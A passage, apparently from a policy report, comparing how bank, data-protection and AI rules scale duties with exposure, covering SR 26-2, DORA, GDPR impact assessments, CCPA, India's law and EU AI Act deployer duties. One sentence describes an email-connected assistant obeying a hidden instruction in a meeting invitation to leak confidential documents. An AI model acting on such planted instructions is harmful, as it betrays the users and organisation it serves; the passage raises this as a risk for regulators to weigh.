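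The agencies planned to follow the exclusion with a request for information, which asks the public for evidence and comments and often comes before new guidance. In its April bulletin, the OCC (2026) announced that the agencies would issue the request "in the near future" and that it would cover banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy notice, still described the request as planned. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, does not include it. A joint request from the three agencies would normally appear there, so it has probably not come out.

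The OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners on 4 November, mainly for generative and agentic systems. It calls these systems "super intelligence", following an executive order that uses the phrase for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests grading each use by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. It gives the example that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

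Under the April definition, that payment agent would probably not be a model. The November approach is closer to a duty based on exposure. It also uses broader factors, including whether a decision can be reversed, how it affects customers and how sensitive the data are, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The emergency-loan model would look much more important by these standards. But the framework creates no expectations for banks, and most of its suggestions concern what a bank "may" do.

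Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published AI questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, most of them with assets far below $30 billion, so these may apply to many of the banks for which SR 26-2 has little relevance.

### Singapore's three dimensions and Britain's tiers

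The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, included generative AI and agents from the start in the AI risk guidelines it proposed for all financial institutions in November 2025. It took comments until 31 January 2026. Under the proposal, firms would have 12 months to adapt once the authority issued the final version.

A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and grade each one on impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is what a failure would do to the firm, its customers and others. Complexity covers the technology and how new it is. Reliance is how much the firm depends on the system, including how far the system acts without a person. The firm would then use the grade to set its controls, including data management, fairness checks, human oversight and monitoring.

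Complexity is the only part of the grading scheme that depends on the model itself rather than its use. Including it makes sense because a loan officer can see why a points table refused someone but may not be able to tell why a language model did. It also means that a trivial use of a language model may start with a higher grade than a trivial use of a spreadsheet.

Industry critics object that the proposed controls do not scale consistently with the grade. Suppose a bank has 400 AI uses, 380 of them minor. If each minor use takes ten hours of paperwork and each serious one takes a hundred, the bank spends 3,800 hours on the minor uses and 2,000 on the serious ones. Some review is unavoidable, since a bank cannot know that a use is minor until somebody has looked at it, but a short entry in the inventory would be enough for most minor uses. The guidelines would be easier to apply if they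 stated which controls a firm may drop at the lowest grade.

Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has asked banks to sort their models into tiers. Its principles apply to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models. The tier depends on materiality and complexity, and a bank can measure materiality by the number of customers affected as well as by money. For AI, complexity includes how hard the model is to explain and how likely it is to be biased. The authority also wants people independent of the model's developers to reassess the tier, which partly addresses the problem of banks grading their own models.

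### One language model, two grades

Suppose a bank buys access to one language model and uses it both to summarise internal meetings and to decide applications for home loans. Singapore's three dimensions, with reversibility added from the OCC's list, might give these results:

| | Summarising meetings | Deciding home loans |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Someone misses a task | An applicant loses a home, or the bank lends to people who cannot repay |
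| Complexity | A language model doing a familiar job | The same model weighing financial records and giving reasons |
| Reliance | People who attended can correct the summary | High if the model decides alone, lower if an officer reviews each case |
| Reversibility | Edit the document | The bank can reconsider, but the house may have gone to another buyer |
| Grade | Low | High |
| Sensible duties | An inventory entry, limits on who can read the summaries and occasional spot checks | Tests on past applications before use, an officer's approval of each refusal, records of the reasons, regular checks of defaults and complaints, and a way to switch the model off |

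Both uses involve the same weights, training data and developer, so a rule triggered by capability would treat them alike. The duties differ only because the bank uses the output differently. The EU AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, whatever grade a bank would give it.

The grades hold only while the uses stay the same. If the bank starts to summarise meetings with borrowers and puts the summaries into their loan files, the summariser becomes part of the lending process. A summary that omits "she starts a better job in May" could then lead the bank to refuse her a mortgage. Under SR 26-2, a bank should consider further analysis when it extends a model beyond its original purpose. The OCC's examiners may likewise look for a new assessment after a material change. Such a change can be hard to notice because no one may have approved it. An employee might have pasted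 a summary into a file for convenience.

Capability also matters more if the summariser can do more than summarise. An assistant with access to every employee's email could follow a hidden instruction in a meeting invitation and send confidential documents to an outsider. A more capable assistant could do more with the same access. Morrison Foerster note that the OCC's framework treats the breadth of an agent's permissions as something an attacker can exploit. A bank therefore has to grade what the system can do with its permissions, as well as the job the bank bought it for.

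### Fifty sound plans that fail together

So far each bank has judged its own uses. But 50 banks could all use one developer's model to screen a tenth of their payments for fraud, and all could plan to send those payments to the same firm of human checkers during an outage. That firm might have enough staff for only five banks. The plan would then work if one bank lost its connection, but if the developer's service failed, 45 banks would have nobody to check those payments.

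A supervisor who read the banks' plans one at a time could approve them all, because each bank's dependence on a supplier may look small even when the whole sector's dependence is large. This aggregation gap differs from the problem of the shared hiring program, which wrongly rejects the same people everywhere, because a model that banks share can cause harm by going offline, even if it never makes a mistake.

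SR 26-2 calls for a bank to consider its models together, including any data, assumptions or methods they share, but only within that bank. In its AI framework, the OCC avoids implying that even a single bank must add up its AI risk. Guidance on suppliers has also become lighter. SR 11-7 called for banks to keep contingency plans for disruptions at a supplier, but SR 26-2 does not explicitly do so. Sullivan & Cromwell advise banks that depend heavily on suppliers to consider this change carefully.

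A bank may not know which developers it depends on. It might buy fraud screening, customer service and document checking from three companies and believe it has spread its risk, when all three products run on the same language model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods. They still expect the bank to learn how the product works and check its results, but results alone are unlikely to reveal who made the underlying model.

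Supervisors are aware of the problem. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three top US regulators have been asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they use Chinese technology and can control increasingly autonomous systems. Its sources expected regulators to focus more on outside technology suppliers. In September the OCC proposed guidance on third-party risk and issued a joint statement on supervising the companies that provide core services to community banks. In November it extended the comment period for the guidance.

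### Putting the duty on the supplier

The European Union tracks how much its financial firms collectively depend on each technology supplier. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025 and requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers. For important functions, the register must also cover the subcontractors that the service effectively relies on. National supervisors pass the registers to the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, which can then see whether, for example, 50 modest contracts all depend on one company.

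The authorities use four criteria to decide whether a supplier is critical:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of its financial customers and their total assets;
- how important those customers are to the financial system, and how far they depend on one another;
- how much they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors;
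- how hard it would be to replace the supplier or move the work elsewhere.

This is close to the Basel score for banks, which also includes substitutability among its criteria. It also moves part of the burden to the supplier that causes the shared dependence, though banks keep their own duties. One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer and can demand documents, inspect the supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier refuses to provide information, it faces daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. It does not have to follow the recommendations, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

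The European authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and several telecommunications and consulting firms, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and sell access to models through their clouds, but they are listed as suppliers of cloud and other technology services. If a bank uses an unlisted developer's model through one of these clouds, the overseer has direct powers over the cloud company but not the developer.

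DORA's definition of technology services is broad enough to cover selling access to a language model, so a model developer could join the list once enough financial firms depend on it. But the list may be out of date by the time it is published. National supervisors had to pass on the first registers by 30 April 2025, more than six months before the list came out, and a software supplier can switch all its customers to another model in an afternoon.

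Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", in force since January 2025. The Treasury can designate a company if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It considers how many firms use the company's services and how essential those services are. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators then set rules for the company and oversee it directly. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any company, and pressed it to act on AI and cloud suppliers.

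Neither regime takes account of how dangerous a supplier's model could be in the wrong hands.

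## Data protection duties that depend on the scale and sensitivity of processing

The bank rules apply to a few thousand supervised firms, most of which already employ people to deal with regulators. Data protection law applies to almost every organisation in Europe, including dentists and football clubs, so its duties have to be much lighter for some than for others. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives everyone the same core duties and adds more as the risk to people rises. It covers any AI system that handles personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person.

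Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In AI cases this is usually the deployer, such as a clinic that runs an AI system on its patients' records. A company that handles the data on the clinic's behalf, such as a cloud host, is a processor and has fewer duties.

### How the duties build up

Every controller needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or a contract. It must collect no more than it needs, tell people what it does with their data, and answer their requests to see, correct or delete them. The other main duties depend on risk in different ways:

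| Duty | When it applies | Role of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Always, with measures that suit the risk, the cost and the available technology | One part of the risk |
| Written records of processing | Always with 250 or more employees; below that, if the processing is regular, risky or involves sensitive data | Only through staff numbers |
| Reporting a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours | Unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | One part of the risk |
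| Data protection officer, an independent adviser on compliance | Public bodies, and organisations whose core work involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data | Decisive outside the public sector |
| Impact assessment | If the processing is likely to create a high risk | Decisive in some cases |
| Consulting the regulator before starting | If the assessment finds a high risk that the controller cannot reduce enough | One part of the risk |

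Sensitive data include genetic and biometric data, and data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sex life. Criminal records have their own rules but are treated in much the same way for these duties.

The exemption from record-keeping helps few small firms. A business with ten employees processes data regularly when it runs its monthly payroll, and a doctor with one receptionist holds health data, so both must keep records. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 employees and making high-risk processing the only exception.

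Consulting the regulator is the last step, and few controllers should need it. The regulator has eight weeks to reply, or 14 in complex cases, and can forbid the processing. Irreversibility matters most at this step. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) treat a remaining risk as unacceptable if, for example, people may be unable to overcome the consequences, such as when a leak endangers someone's life. The European Data Protection Board, which succeeded this body of national regulators, adopted the guidelines in 2018.

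### When an impact assessment is compulsory

A data protection impact assessment is a document that the controller writes before it starts to use the data. It describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, sets out the risks to people and lists the safeguards. A company that skips a required assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

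Article 35 of the GDPR names three cases in which a controller must write one:

- automated processing that evaluates people systematically and extensively, and leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a place open to the public.

Automated evaluation requires an assessment no matter how few people it affects. A lender whose software decides 300 applications a year from detailed financial profiles could therefore need one. Processing sensitive data and monitoring public areas are on the list only when done at large scale, so keeping 300 medical histories on file would not qualify by itself.

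The three cases are only examples of high risk. National regulators must also publish lists of processing that needs an assessment. SCL's *When to Conduct DPIAs?* explains that they must submit these lists for European review when the processing affects people in several member states.

### Why "large scale" has no number

The GDPR does not define large scale. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Officers (‘DPOs’)* (2016) offer four factors, which the later guidelines on impact assessments repeat:

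- the number of people concerned, or their share of the relevant population;
- the volume of data, or the range of different items;
- how long the processing lasts;
- the geographical area it covers.

Processing can count as large-scale even if it covers few people, when those people are a large share of the relevant population. A register of 400 people with a rare disease, for example, might include nearly every patient in the country. The Working Party's examples of large-scale processing include a hospital's patient records and the travel-card data from a city's public transport. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) excludes a single doctor's patient files from the large-scale category.

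Legislators considered numerical thresholds. The Commission's 2012 draft would have required a data protection officer in companies with 250 or more employees. In 2014 the Parliament preferred a threshold based on processing the data of 5,000 people within 12 months. The final law contains neither, with good reason, since processing 5,000 addresses for a gardening newsletter puts people at far less risk than processing 5,000 HIV test results. The Working Party thought no single figure could suit every situation, but left open the possibility that a standard practice would develop.

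Some national regulators then set their own figures. The Dutch authority counts a general practice as large-scale if it keeps its patients' data in one system and either has more than 10,000 registered patients or treats more than 10,000 a year. It counts hospitals as large-scale regardless of patient numbers. Estonia's authority set thresholds of 5,000 people for sensitive data and criminal records, 10,000 for data that could expose people to risks such as fraud, and 50,000 for everything else. When the European Data Protection Board reviewed the national lists in 2018, it asked regulators to replace explicit figures with a reference to the four factors. Britain kept the GDPR's wording after leaving the EU, and its regulator has not set a figure for large scale, according to Dastra, a compliance-software company.

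So a practice with 8,000 patients gets a fairly clear answer in the Netherlands, a different one in Estonia and a list of considerations in most other countries. The Working Party advises organisations to write the assessment anyway if they are in doubt. That is sensible for a hospital, but it puts the burden of the law's vagueness on the organisations least able to pay for legal advice. On the other hand, a vague test is harder to game. A bank can reduce its derivatives to get under a published score, and a Dutch practice with 12,000 patients could, in theory, split them between two computer systems. Neither tactic would work well against a regulator who can also consider duration, geography and the range of data.

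### The same medical assistant in two places

The Working Party's guidelines also list nine criteria for deciding whether processing needs an impact assessment. Processing that meets two of them usually does, and meeting one can be enough. A controller whose processing meets several can still decide against an assessment if it records good reasons.

Suppose an AI assistant reads a patient's records, asks about symptoms and suggests how urgently the patient needs care. A doctor who works alone uses it for 1,800 patients and makes every decision herself. A national health service uses the same assistant for 12 million people, feeds it hospital and pharmacy records, and lets it decide who gets an appointment.

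| Criterion | Single doctor | National service |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Yes, it predicts their health | Yes |
| Automated decisions with serious effects | No, the doctor decides | Yes |
| Systematic monitoring | No | No, unless it also tracks patients between contacts |
| Sensitive data | Yes | Yes |
| Large scale | No | Yes |
| Combining data in ways people would not expect | No | Possibly, depending on what patients know |
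| Vulnerable people | Yes, patients | Yes |
| New technology | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping people from a service or a right | No | Yes, it can refuse an appointment |

The national service meets at least seven criteria, so it needs an assessment, and it also needs a data protection officer. The doctor meets four, which would normally be enough to require an assessment even though her practice is not large-scale. But the recital that excludes single doctors from "large scale" also states that an assessment should not be mandatory for them, and the Article 29 Working Party lists an individual doctor's patient files as an example that meets two criteria and still needs none. That example does not involve scoring patients with new software, as this doctor does, so a careful doctor in her position would probably write a short assessment.

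Of the nine criteria, the one for new technology is closest to a capability test, but it depends on how unfamiliar a technology is, which has little to do with how powerful it is. A weak symptom checker meets the criterion in its first year, while a much stronger model might stop meeting it once every medical practice has one.

The test also applies to each controller separately. If 5,000 doctors each use the assistant for 1,800 patients, it reaches 9 million people, yet none of the practices counts as large-scale. The GDPR partly addresses this, because a processor may have to appoint a data protection officer based on the combined processing it does for all its customers. A company that hosts the assistant for 5,000 practices would very likely need one, but the duty to assess the impact stays with each doctor. If the assistant runs on the doctors' own computers, there may be no processor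 at all.

The 5,000 doctors could share a reference assessment instead of each writing one from scratch, provided each of them carried out the safeguards it describes. The GDPR allows one assessment for similar operations with similar risks, and the Working Party gives the example of a group of towns that install the same kind of camera system. Sharing would avoid duplicated work, although somebody would have to organise it.

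### California counts consumers, India names companies

California starts with a number. The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to a for-profit company that does business in the state and meets one of three conditions:

- its yearly revenue exceeds a limit that rises with inflation, $26.625 million since January 2025;
- it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, where sharing means passing it on for targeted advertising;
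- it earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

The original 2018 law set the consumer threshold at 50,000 and counted devices toward it, so one person with a phone, a laptop and a tablet could count three times. A website could reach the threshold in a year with 137 new devices a day. Voters approved the higher figure in 2020 and removed devices from the count.

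A company can check these conditions against its accounts, but the count of people leaves out those whose data it only uses. A start-up with 2 million users and $8 million in revenue could hold intimate conversations about their health and still fall outside the Act, as long as it did not trade in the data. Other health privacy laws might apply to it. Under the GDPR, the same company would have the core duties from its first user and would almost certainly have to write an impact assessment.

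California also adjusts the duties of covered companies to risk. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require a risk assessment for activities such as selling personal information or using sensitive data. They also require regular cybersecurity audits from companies above the revenue limit that process the data of 250,000 consumers or the sensitive data of 50,000. One person's sensitive data thus counts as much as five people's ordinary data. In Estonia's figures, the ratio is ten to one. Nobody can derive the right ratio from theory, but publishing one lets people debate it.

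Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, the government can designate a company, or a class of companies, as a "significant data fiduciary" (a data fiduciary is roughly what the GDPR calls a controller). The government considers the volume and sensitivity of the data, the risk to people's rights, and possible effects on elections, public order and the security of the state. The Act sets no minimum number of users for designation and has no separate category of sensitive data, so the government has a lot of discretion.

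A designated company must appoint a data protection officer based in India and hire an independent auditor. Rules issued in November 2025 also require it to carry out an impact assessment and an audit every 12 months, and to check that its technical measures, including its algorithms, are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The rules gave companies 18 months to prepare for most of their duties. A different duty in the rules does depend on user counts. Social media and online shopping companies with at least 20 million registered users in India, and gaming companies with at least 5 million, must generally delete the data of users who have been inactive for three years.

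Designation tells a company definitively whether the duties apply to it, and lets the government consider facts that no formula includes. But a service can grow for years before the government designates it, and a company with political connections may never be designated. California's audit threshold would give the most predictable result for the national medical assistant, while the GDPR's criteria are the most likely of the three to cover the risk from a small service with very intimate data.

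### What compliance costs small firms

A law can be proportionate to risk and still burden small organisations more, because much of the work is the same for one patient or a million. Suppose the single doctor spends 40 hours on her impact assessment and the national service spends 400 hours on its assessment. That is about 1.3 minutes per patient for the doctor and about a tenth of a second per patient for the national service.

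Large companies can also gain because customers think they are the safer choice. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied this among companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video and similar services. They used a French internet connection to open the home pages of 27,303 popular websites from the EU, the United States, Canada and the global rankings, and recorded every outside vendor that the browser contacted. They scanned the sites just before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 and 13 more times by early December.

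A week after the start date, the average site had cut its number of vendors by about 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. The cuts favoured the biggest vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage market shares and runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171, which is equivalent to a market going from 68 equally large vendors to 58.

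In advertising, the concentration index rose by 25 per cent. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival dropped one, it kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase, since concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6 per cent. The index also rose more among vendors likely to use personal data (19 per cent) than among the others (6 per cent), as one would expect if the privacy law was the cause.

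Websites with a small share of visitors from the EU cut more vendors than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect they did so because fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. If so, the size of the possible fine mattered more to these sites than the number of Europeans whose data they handled.

The effect had mostly faded by the end of 2018. Overall vendor numbers and concentration were back where they had started, though advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. The later figures are harder to interpret because the study has only one scan from before the GDPR and no clean comparison group, since American sites had to comply if they targeted Europeans. Vendor use had also already been growing by about 6 per cent a year, and regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Market share here means the number of links to websites, so the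 data don't show whether the large vendors earned more or raised their prices. The sudden drop around the start date is strong evidence of a short-term effect, but the evidence for a lasting one is limited to advertising.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, concludes that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly at a disadvantage. The vendor data alone do not support "increasingly". *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021), a study of website visits, offers more support. It found that less popular sites did worse after the GDPR than popular ones, and that the increase in concentration was strongest in the first three to nine months but still present after 18.

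The best evidence on how costs vary with firm size comes from cloud computing. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored about 26 per cent less data and used about 15 per cent less computing than the American comparison would predict.

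From these changes the researchers estimated how much more expensive data had become. The reasoning is that a firm which starts to use less data per hour of computing, when cloud prices and technology do not explain the shift, is acting as if data had a higher price. They put the average increase at 22.4 per cent, and it fell steadily with the number of employees:

| Firms by number of employees | Estimated increase in the cost of data |
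|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 29% |
| Second fifth | 27% |
| Middle fifth | 23% |
| Fourth fifth | 19% |
| Largest fifth | 14% |

These are estimates from a model, and the estimated cost was below zero for about 15 per cent of individual firms, which Demirer and colleagues attribute mainly to noise. The method assumes that EU and American industries would have followed the same trends without the GDPR. It leaves out multinationals, one-off costs and the value of better privacy. Data are a small part of what firms spend, so total variable costs rose by only about 0.6 per cent in software and 0.1 per cent in manufacturing.

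These duties therefore do burden small firms, though probably only modestly in most industries. Exempting firms with few employees would still be a poor remedy, because five people can run an app that tracks 50 million phones. Shared assessments and ready-made templates would lower the fixed cost of compliance without removing protection for the people whose data is processed.

### The stalled proposal to simplify the GDPR

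The European Commission proposed broader changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission promoted the package as a way to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. The proposal would replace the national lists for impact assessments with EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need one, and add a common template. This would help companies that operate in several countries, and the template could give small companies a form to fill in.

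The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would count as personal only for an organisation that could realistically identify the person. This could have freed some AI developers from the GDPR for data that their customers had stripped of names. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that the position keeps the present definition and adds wording on pseudonymised data, which are harder to link to a person.

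None of this is law yet. The proposal is separate from the AI Omnibus, a companion law that changed the AI Act and that the EU had adopted by 1 July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026). The changes to the GDPR still need the approval of the Parliament, whose members tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In early December, Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Swedish business federation, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided.

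### Harm without personal data, and developers at a distance

Even if applied perfectly, the GDPR would not address some of the most dangerous uses of AI. Software that sets the dose of chlorine in a city's water may affect a million people without processing any personal data. In the case of the restricted research model from the start of the comparison, the GDPR protects the people whose details appear in the training data and the 50 researchers who log in, but an impact assessment would not require anyone to check whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

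Even when personal data are involved, the duty may still fall on someone who cannot fix the problem. Suppose the medical assistant underrates the symptoms of heart attacks in women. Its developer was a controller when training the model on personal data, and may have had to assess the risks to the people whose data it used. But the women who later describe their chest pain to a doctor are different people, and the doctor is the controller for their data. She may notice the fault and stop using the assistant, but she cannot retrain it.

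If the assistant runs on the developer's servers, the developer is usually the doctor's processor and must give her information for the assessment. If she downloads the model, the developer never handles patients' records and has no duties under the GDPR for her use of it. The law only encourages product makers to take data protection into account. The Working Party suggests that a manufacturer could assess its own product, as a smart meter maker might for the electricity companies that install its meters. This is voluntary, and each electricity company must still assess its own use. The AI Act also requires some deployers, rather than developers, to write a fundamental rights assessment.

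## The EU AI Act's duties for deployers, set by purpose

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on AI systems for those it classes as high-risk, based on their purpose. A lender that scores fifty loan applicants a year therefore has the same list of duties as one that scores five million. If both use software that wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants, the small lender turns away one person by mistake each year and the large one turns away 100,000.

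The Act's definition of risk fits this approach. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the definition as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The expected-harm calculation for the household chatbot and the research model also included the number of uses.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

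### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under the first route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to check that product before it goes on sale. The medical assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care would probably qualify as a medical device.

The second route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

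- biometrics, including emotion recognition;
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity;
- education, for example software that marks exams or decides admissions;
- employment, from sifting job applications to monitoring staff;
- essential services, including credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and eligibility for public benefits;
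- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- courts and elections.

The annex names particular uses within each area. For credit, it covers systems that judge the creditworthiness of individuals, except those that detect fraud. Software that scores loans to companies is therefore outside the class, even if thousands of jobs depend on the loans. The asylum office with a few thousand cases a year would be inside the class, and its duties would be the same if it had a few million. The software that sets the dose of chlorine in a city's water would probably be inside the class too, although it falls outside data protection law.

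The 2026 regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes. A system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. In a client alert, the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) warns that calling a component a "performance optimiser" will not help a manufacturer if a realistic failure could injure someone.

### The exemption for minor tasks

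A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It has to meet one of four conditions, which might look like this at a lender:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Copying figures from payslips into a form |
| It improves the result of work a person has already finished | Polishing a letter that a loan officer wrote |
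| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review | Flagging that one branch has started to refuse more people |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translating foreign bank statements before an officer reads them |

The exemption never covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances or reliability. Credit scoring of individuals is profiling, so neither lender can use the exemption.

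The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration duty. But the Parliament and the Council kept a simpler version after European data protection authorities objected, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

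The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, interpret the exemption narrowly. They assess an AI agent as a whole, even if each of its steps would be exempt alone. For example, if a lender's agent translates bank statements, extracts each applicant's income and ranks the applicants, the lender could not claim the exemption on the grounds that translation is a minor task.

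### How exposure shapes the list

Article 7 lets the Commission add new uses to Annex III, provided that they fall within the eight areas and are at least as risky as the uses already there. It has to consider several facts that belong to exposure:

- how widely people use the system or are likely to;
- the nature and amount of the data, and especially whether they are sensitive;
- how severe the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall mainly on one group;
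- how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome.

Under the last test, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider how independently the system acts, whether people can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, what harm has already occurred and what good the system does. It can apply the same criteria to remove a use from the list.

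The Commission weighs these facts for a whole category of systems. This avoids a weakness of data protection law, which treats each doctor's practice separately even when thousands of doctors use the same assistant. If 2,000 small lenders each score fifty people, the category affects 100,000, which is a good reason to put duties on all of them. But once a use is on the list, an individual deployer's duties do not depend on how many people it affects. The category's total does not explain why a lender with five million applicants should have no more duties than the others.

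### What a deployer has to do

Most of the work falls on the provider, which must manage the system's risks, test and document it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer's duties concern daily operation. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a page in its online guide to the Act, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign competent people to oversee the system, with enough authority and support;
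- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may be dangerous;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Employers must also inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, and public authorities may use only systems registered in the EU database.

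None of these duties depends on a minimum number of users or decisions. A deployer must report a serious incident immediately. A single death can qualify, as can a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against one of the small lender's fifty applicants could require a report. Scale can affect who supervises a system, because the Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems built into very large online platforms, but it does not change the deployer's duties.

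Human oversight is much harder to provide at scale. The small lender's only loan officer could read every file. If the large lender refused 40 per cent of its applicants and had an officer spend ten minutes on each refusal, the two million refusals would take about 333,000 hours, the work of some 200 full-time staff. Article 26 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee, so the large lender could rely on spot checks if the provider's instructions allow it. The same duty could then protect its applicants less than it protects the small lender's.

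### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires two groups of deployers to assess in advance how a system could affect people's rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. The first is public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples. They need an assessment for any use on the Annex III list except critical infrastructure. The second group, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* explains, is deployers that use AI to score individuals' credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

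Whether a deployer must carry out an assessment depends little on how many people its system affects. A supermarket chain that screens two million job applications needs no assessment, because recruitment is not one of the uses for which private companies must do one. Credit scoring is, so a village credit union needs an assessment even if it scores only fifty borrowers. The water company is exempt for its chlorine software, although a million people drink the water.

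The duty also applies only to systems that are high-risk because Annex III lists their use. A doctor would not need an assessment for an assistant that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A national health service that uses the same assistant to decide who gets an appointment would probably need one, because controlling access to public healthcare is a listed use.

The assessment must cover:

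- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the categories of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

This list, from the European Commission's *Article 27* page, includes categories of people but no headcount. Two lenders that use the same software every working day could therefore give almost the same answers, even if one scores a hundred times as many applicants. A good assessment would still mention how many applicants the lender scores, since that affects how many complaints it must be able to handle.

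A deployer makes the assessment before first using the system and updates it if something important changes. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one the provider has made, so 2,000 small lenders with the same software don't all have to start from nothing. The deployer then reports the results to the national authority that enforces the Act.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027, and that deployers will have to use the final version. An automated questionnaire should follow. The Act's list of breaches that carry EU-wide maximum fines leaves out Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment will mostly depend on national law, unlike the penalty for skipping a data protection assessment.

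### Doing the same work only once

A credit scorer will usually need both assessments, and both describe the process, the risks to people and the safeguards. The original Act stated only that the rights assessment should "complement" the data protection one. Since July 2026, the deployer may refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them in, and the Commission's template must allow for this. Article 26 also requires deployers to use the provider's information about the system when they write the data protection assessment.

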